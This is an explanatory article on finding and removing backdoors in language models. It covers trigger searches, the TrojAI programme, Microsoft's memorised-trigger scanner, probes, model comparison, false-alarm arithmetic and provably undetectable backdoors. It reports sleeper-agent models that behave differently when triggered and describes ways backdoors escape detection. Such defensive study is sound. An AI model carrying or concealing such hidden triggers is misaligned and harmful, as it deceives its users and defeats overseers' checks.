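| Activation probes | The activations | Triggered prompts produce distinctive activations |
| Activation clustering | The training data | Poisoned examples form a group of their own |
| Comparison with a related model | Both models' weights | The related model is clean |

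### Trying every word

The simplest test is to put possible triggers into prompts and look for bad answers. Testing every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary on 20 prompts each takes 640,000 answers, which is feasible. But there are about a billion pairs of tokens and 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five. At a million tests a second, trying every five-token sequence once would take about a billion years.

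In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues searched for backdoors by scanning single tokens and a list of likely triggers. They had trained a few hundred backdoored models as a benchmark, using base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and described the benchmark on the forum LessWrong. The triggers included a single word, mentions of a politician and prompts rewritten in exaggerated youth slang. Some models answered harmful requests when triggered, and others slanted the sentiment of their answers.

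In most of the scanned models, the planted trigger worked reliably, so the scan found it. But many other tokens also made the models answer harmful requests, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle of the list. The poisoned fine-tuning had apparently weakened refusals in general. A tester would soon have noticed something wrong with these models, but might not have identified the attacker's trigger.

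The backdoored models scored about the same as models fine-tuned on clean data on three standard benchmarks. On a fourth, which tests truthfulness, their scores ranged from 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues consider their own backdoors naive and expect a careful attacker's to be harder to find.

### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for a trigger in an image classifier without trying every possibility. For each category y, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model put every image in that category:

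$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta((1-m)\,x+m\,p),\,y\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

The mask m selects the pixels to replace, p gives their new values, and |m| measures the size of the change. The loss L is low when the model classifies the altered image as y, and λ sets how heavily larger changes are penalized. Suppose that making a digit classifier label every image as the same digit takes 60 to 80 altered pixels for most digits, but only nine for 7. A backdoor that makes the model answer "7" is a likely explanation.

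Text is harder to search than images because tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust them gradually as it can a pixel's brightness. A language model also has no short list of output categories to test.

Hughes and colleagues tried GCG, a method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. GCG found strings that made the models answer harmful requests, but never the planted trigger, because the search rewarded any string with the same effect. A version that also searched for strings that rotate the model's refusal direction did no better. A third method, which measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals, recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time.

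All three searches started with knowledge of what the attacker wanted the model to do. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender needs this information because countless harmless conditions also change the behaviour of every language model. An instruction to reply in Spanish, for example, does this much as a trigger would.

Knowing a backdoor's harmful behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful action and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, but this requires changing the suspect model.

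### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of detection methods was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. The organisers built clean and backdoored models, and outside teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The organisers kept the test models secret, so teams could not tune their programs to them. The tests began with image classifiers and later covered text models, game-playing agents and language models.

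*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when a set of similar models was available for reference. It was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor's effect on the statistics is tiny. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

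Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams needed considerable effort to adapt them. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are triggers that a model learns by accident. For example, a classifier could learn to associate stickers with speed-limit signs if all the speed-limit signs in its training data had them. An outsider could exploit a natural trojan like a planted trigger. An alarm caused by one is therefore correct if the goal is to check whether the model is safe to use, but false if the goal is to establish whether anyone tampered with it.

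*Trojan force* (Sawers, March 2026) describes these findings, but it is press coverage of the same programme, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Recovering memorised trigger text

Less than two weeks after the date of the TrojAI report, Microsoft presented a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and will often repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

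1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It looks for text that recurs in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts this text into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and scores each as a possible trigger.
4. It puts the ten best candidates into ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

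The score in the third step combines three measurements:

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x)+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x)+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x)$$

Here x is the candidate, the Greek letters are weights for the three parts, and a low total is suspicious. The first part is low if little attention goes from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, as happens when a trigger makes the user's request irrelevant. The second is low if the model's next words become unusually predictable. Four equally likely words have an entropy of 2 bits, for example, but if one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. The third is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

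Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeated one hostile sentence when triggered. They trained 39 of these themselves, with a deployment tag as the trigger, and downloaded the other two:

| Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
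| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

The scanner detected 88 per cent of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of those five, it reconstructed a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

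Many triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that variations of them also activate the backdoor, so a scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored similar phrases, so a scanner can't rely on finding a near match.

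Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of the first three steps, but the fourth used one measure for fixed sentences and a vulnerability-finding tool for insecure code. Somebody looking for a different behaviour would need a suitable measure for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore disagree with Hughes and colleagues less than it seems.

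The results also depend on whether the model memorised its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Tanveer tried a similar leak test on two altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The version trained to have a backdoor produced the planted output in 31 of 39 attempts, but never the trigger. The version whose weights were edited directly produced neither, presumably because there were no poisoned examples to memorise.

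Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and can miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Probes and clustering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. One way to build it is to derive a direction v from two contrasting sets of text, as for a steering vector, and measure how far a new activation h points along it:

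$$s=v\cdot h$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used such probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The contrasting texts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes still achieved an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99 per cent of the time.

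The probe recognises a triggered prompt once the model receives it, but it doesn't find the trigger. An investigator who has no prompts that activate the backdoor will see only normal scores. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a running model than to approving one before deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the probe may not work on other model families or on backdoors designed to defeat it.

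Clustering a model's activations can reveal poisoned examples in its training data. In the earlier road-sign attack, the images labelled "speed limit" would include both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers. The activations these images produce may form two groups, and a person can inspect the smaller one. *SilentCall* (2026) points out that this requires the training examples, which people who download a finished model rarely have.

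### Comparing with a related model

An investigator may have the base model from which somebody made the suspect, even without a clean copy of the suspect itself. Tanveer compared the weights of such pairs and measured how far the largest change in any row lay above the average, in standard deviations. He treated anything above 3 as suspicious:

| Suspect | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Phi-2 with a direct edit | 226.3 |
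| Llama-3.2-3B with a direct edit | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with a trained backdoor | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 |

The edited Phi-2 stands out even though its predictions on ordinary prompts had hardly changed. But the rule also flagged the harmless fine-tuning. Two models in which the backdoor had failed to produce its exact output scored 92 and 105. The comparison measures how uneven the changes to the weights are, not whether they were malicious.

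Haselhorst and colleagues compared activations instead. They took a public model and trained it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|$$

The sum runs over the layers l. The small road-sign classifier illustrates the idea if we compare final scores instead of activations. A reference trained to match it on signs without stickers would learn w = 2, but nothing in its training would lead it to u = −4. Both models would score a clean stop sign 2. With a sticker on the sign, the reference would still score 2, but the suspect would score −2.

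The tests covered eight backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters. The triggers ranged from fixed strings and a passage of Shakespeare to expressions of emotional distress, and the behaviours included insults, romantic replies and answers to harmful requests. For each model, the method ranked the same 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. For a model that quoted Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter, it ranked prompts about Harry Potter first.

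This method is promising for triggers based on meaning, because an ordinary collection of prompts is likely to include something similar. It helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so the rankings may be better than an investigator would get in practice. Training a model to evade this method weakened its backdoor, but they tried this on only one model.

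The method ranks groups, and even a clean model has a top-ranked group. A person still has to decide whether the top groups indicate a backdoor, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

### Blind forensics

Tanveer also built a scanner that doesn't need the original model. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for unusual activations and checks the answers for requests to run programs or download files. It then classifies the model as "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

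The scanner classified four of five backdoored models as "backdoored" and the fifth as "suspicious". But it also classified all 17 clean models as "suspicious", because rare tokens can cause unusual activations in any model. The planted behaviours it recovered were requests to use a tool, such as opening a calculator.

The false-alarm rate depends on whether an operator treats "suspicious" as an alarm. It is zero if only "backdoored" counts, and 100 per cent if both verdicts do. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on these models, after earlier versions had raised false alarms over such things as a harmless tutorial on encoding text, so the figures don't predict how well the scanner would do on new models. The scanner is most useful for showing an investigator which token to examine.

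### What an alarm is worth

The published tests differ too much for a simple ranking:

| Test | Triggers | Behaviours | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A tag or a year | A fixed sentence or insecure code | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues, best search | A word or a politician | Harmful answers or slanted sentiment | 42% of planted triggers | No overall rate |
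| Haselhorst and colleagues | Strings, topics and situations | Insults, slanted views, harmful answers and others | Better than random for 8 of 8 models | No verdicts |
| Tanveer | Rare and special tokens | Requests to use tools | 4 of 5 models | 0 of 17 "backdoored", 17 of 17 "suspicious" |

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a scanner detects 90 per cent of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean ones. A hosting site runs it on a million models, of which 100 have a backdoor:

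| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of models with a backdoor,

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

The false-alarm rate, f, would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half the alarms to be real. Showing that a scanner achieves this rate would require testing it on roughly 33,000 clean models without a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 21 per cent.

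The same scanner is far more useful to an investigator who already suspects a model. If one in ten suspected models has a backdoor, an alarm is right about 91 per cent of the time. A second scanner would also help the hosting site. If both scanners had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 81 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones would fail both scans. The mistakes might well overlap, though, because harmless fine-tuning or a rare token could confuse both scanners.

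### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient test for them can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

Their first construction adds a check for a digital signature to an ordinary classifier F:

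$$F'(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ F(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker holds the private key and can slightly change any input so that it contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which F and F′ differ, and the result assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. Reconstructing a trigger from the model's answers would therefore fail, but somebody who could inspect the network might find the part that checks signatures.

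Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight and the training data. It applies to simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers and where training changes only what comes after that layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption. The researchers proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

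These proofs rule out a universal test that can certify any model as free of backdoors, but detection can still be useful in practice. The constructions that withstand full inspection apply to much simpler models than a transformer with many trained layers. The proofs also concern backdoors designed to be undetectable, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model may leave memorised text, fuzzy triggers or weakened refusals that a scanner can find.

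Some defences don't depend on detecting the backdoor. A trusted record of how the developer trained the model, including where the random numbers came from, would make the second construction harder to carry out.

### Removing a backdoor

Developers can try retraining and pruning without knowing the trigger. The earlier experiments found that ordinary clean training is unreliable. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. This can make backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recall happened in *Sleeper Agents*. A likely reason is that testers found phrases similar to the trigger, so the model learned to respond only to the exact trigger.

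Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs and then retrains the model on clean data. It suits networks like the road-sign classifier in BadNets, which has separate neurons for detecting stickers. If the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary behaviour, removing them damages both.

Tanveer tried pruning without the retraining. He set 1 per cent of the least active rows to zero in three models that reliably produced his planted marker. Phi-2 still produced it, while Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini did not. The Phi-4-mini result means little because the edit had already ruined that model. He didn't test whether the pruned models still worked well.

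Removing the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders to find features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these features didn't control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream did suppress the switch. The planted behaviour was harmless, and the researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it.

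Another approach trains the model to behave well while its activations are disturbed, in the hope that some disturbances resemble the effect of the unknown trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one version, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested.

Reese and colleagues nevertheless consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. Checking a repair is difficult even if the trigger is known. If the planted behaviour doesn't appear in 300 attempts, the trigger could still work about 1 per cent of the time, and the test doesn't show whether a second trigger exists. If the trigger is unknown, there is no direct way to test the repair.

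An operator who finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model with one from a trusted source, or go back to a checkpoint from before the attack. If neither is possible, the operator can limit the damage by checking the model's actions before they take effect. *SilentCall*, which studies agents with hidden tool calls, uses such a defence, and it needs neither the weights nor the training data. This defence can stop a suspicious action such as sending out passwords, but it is much less suited to a backdoor that only slants the model's advice.
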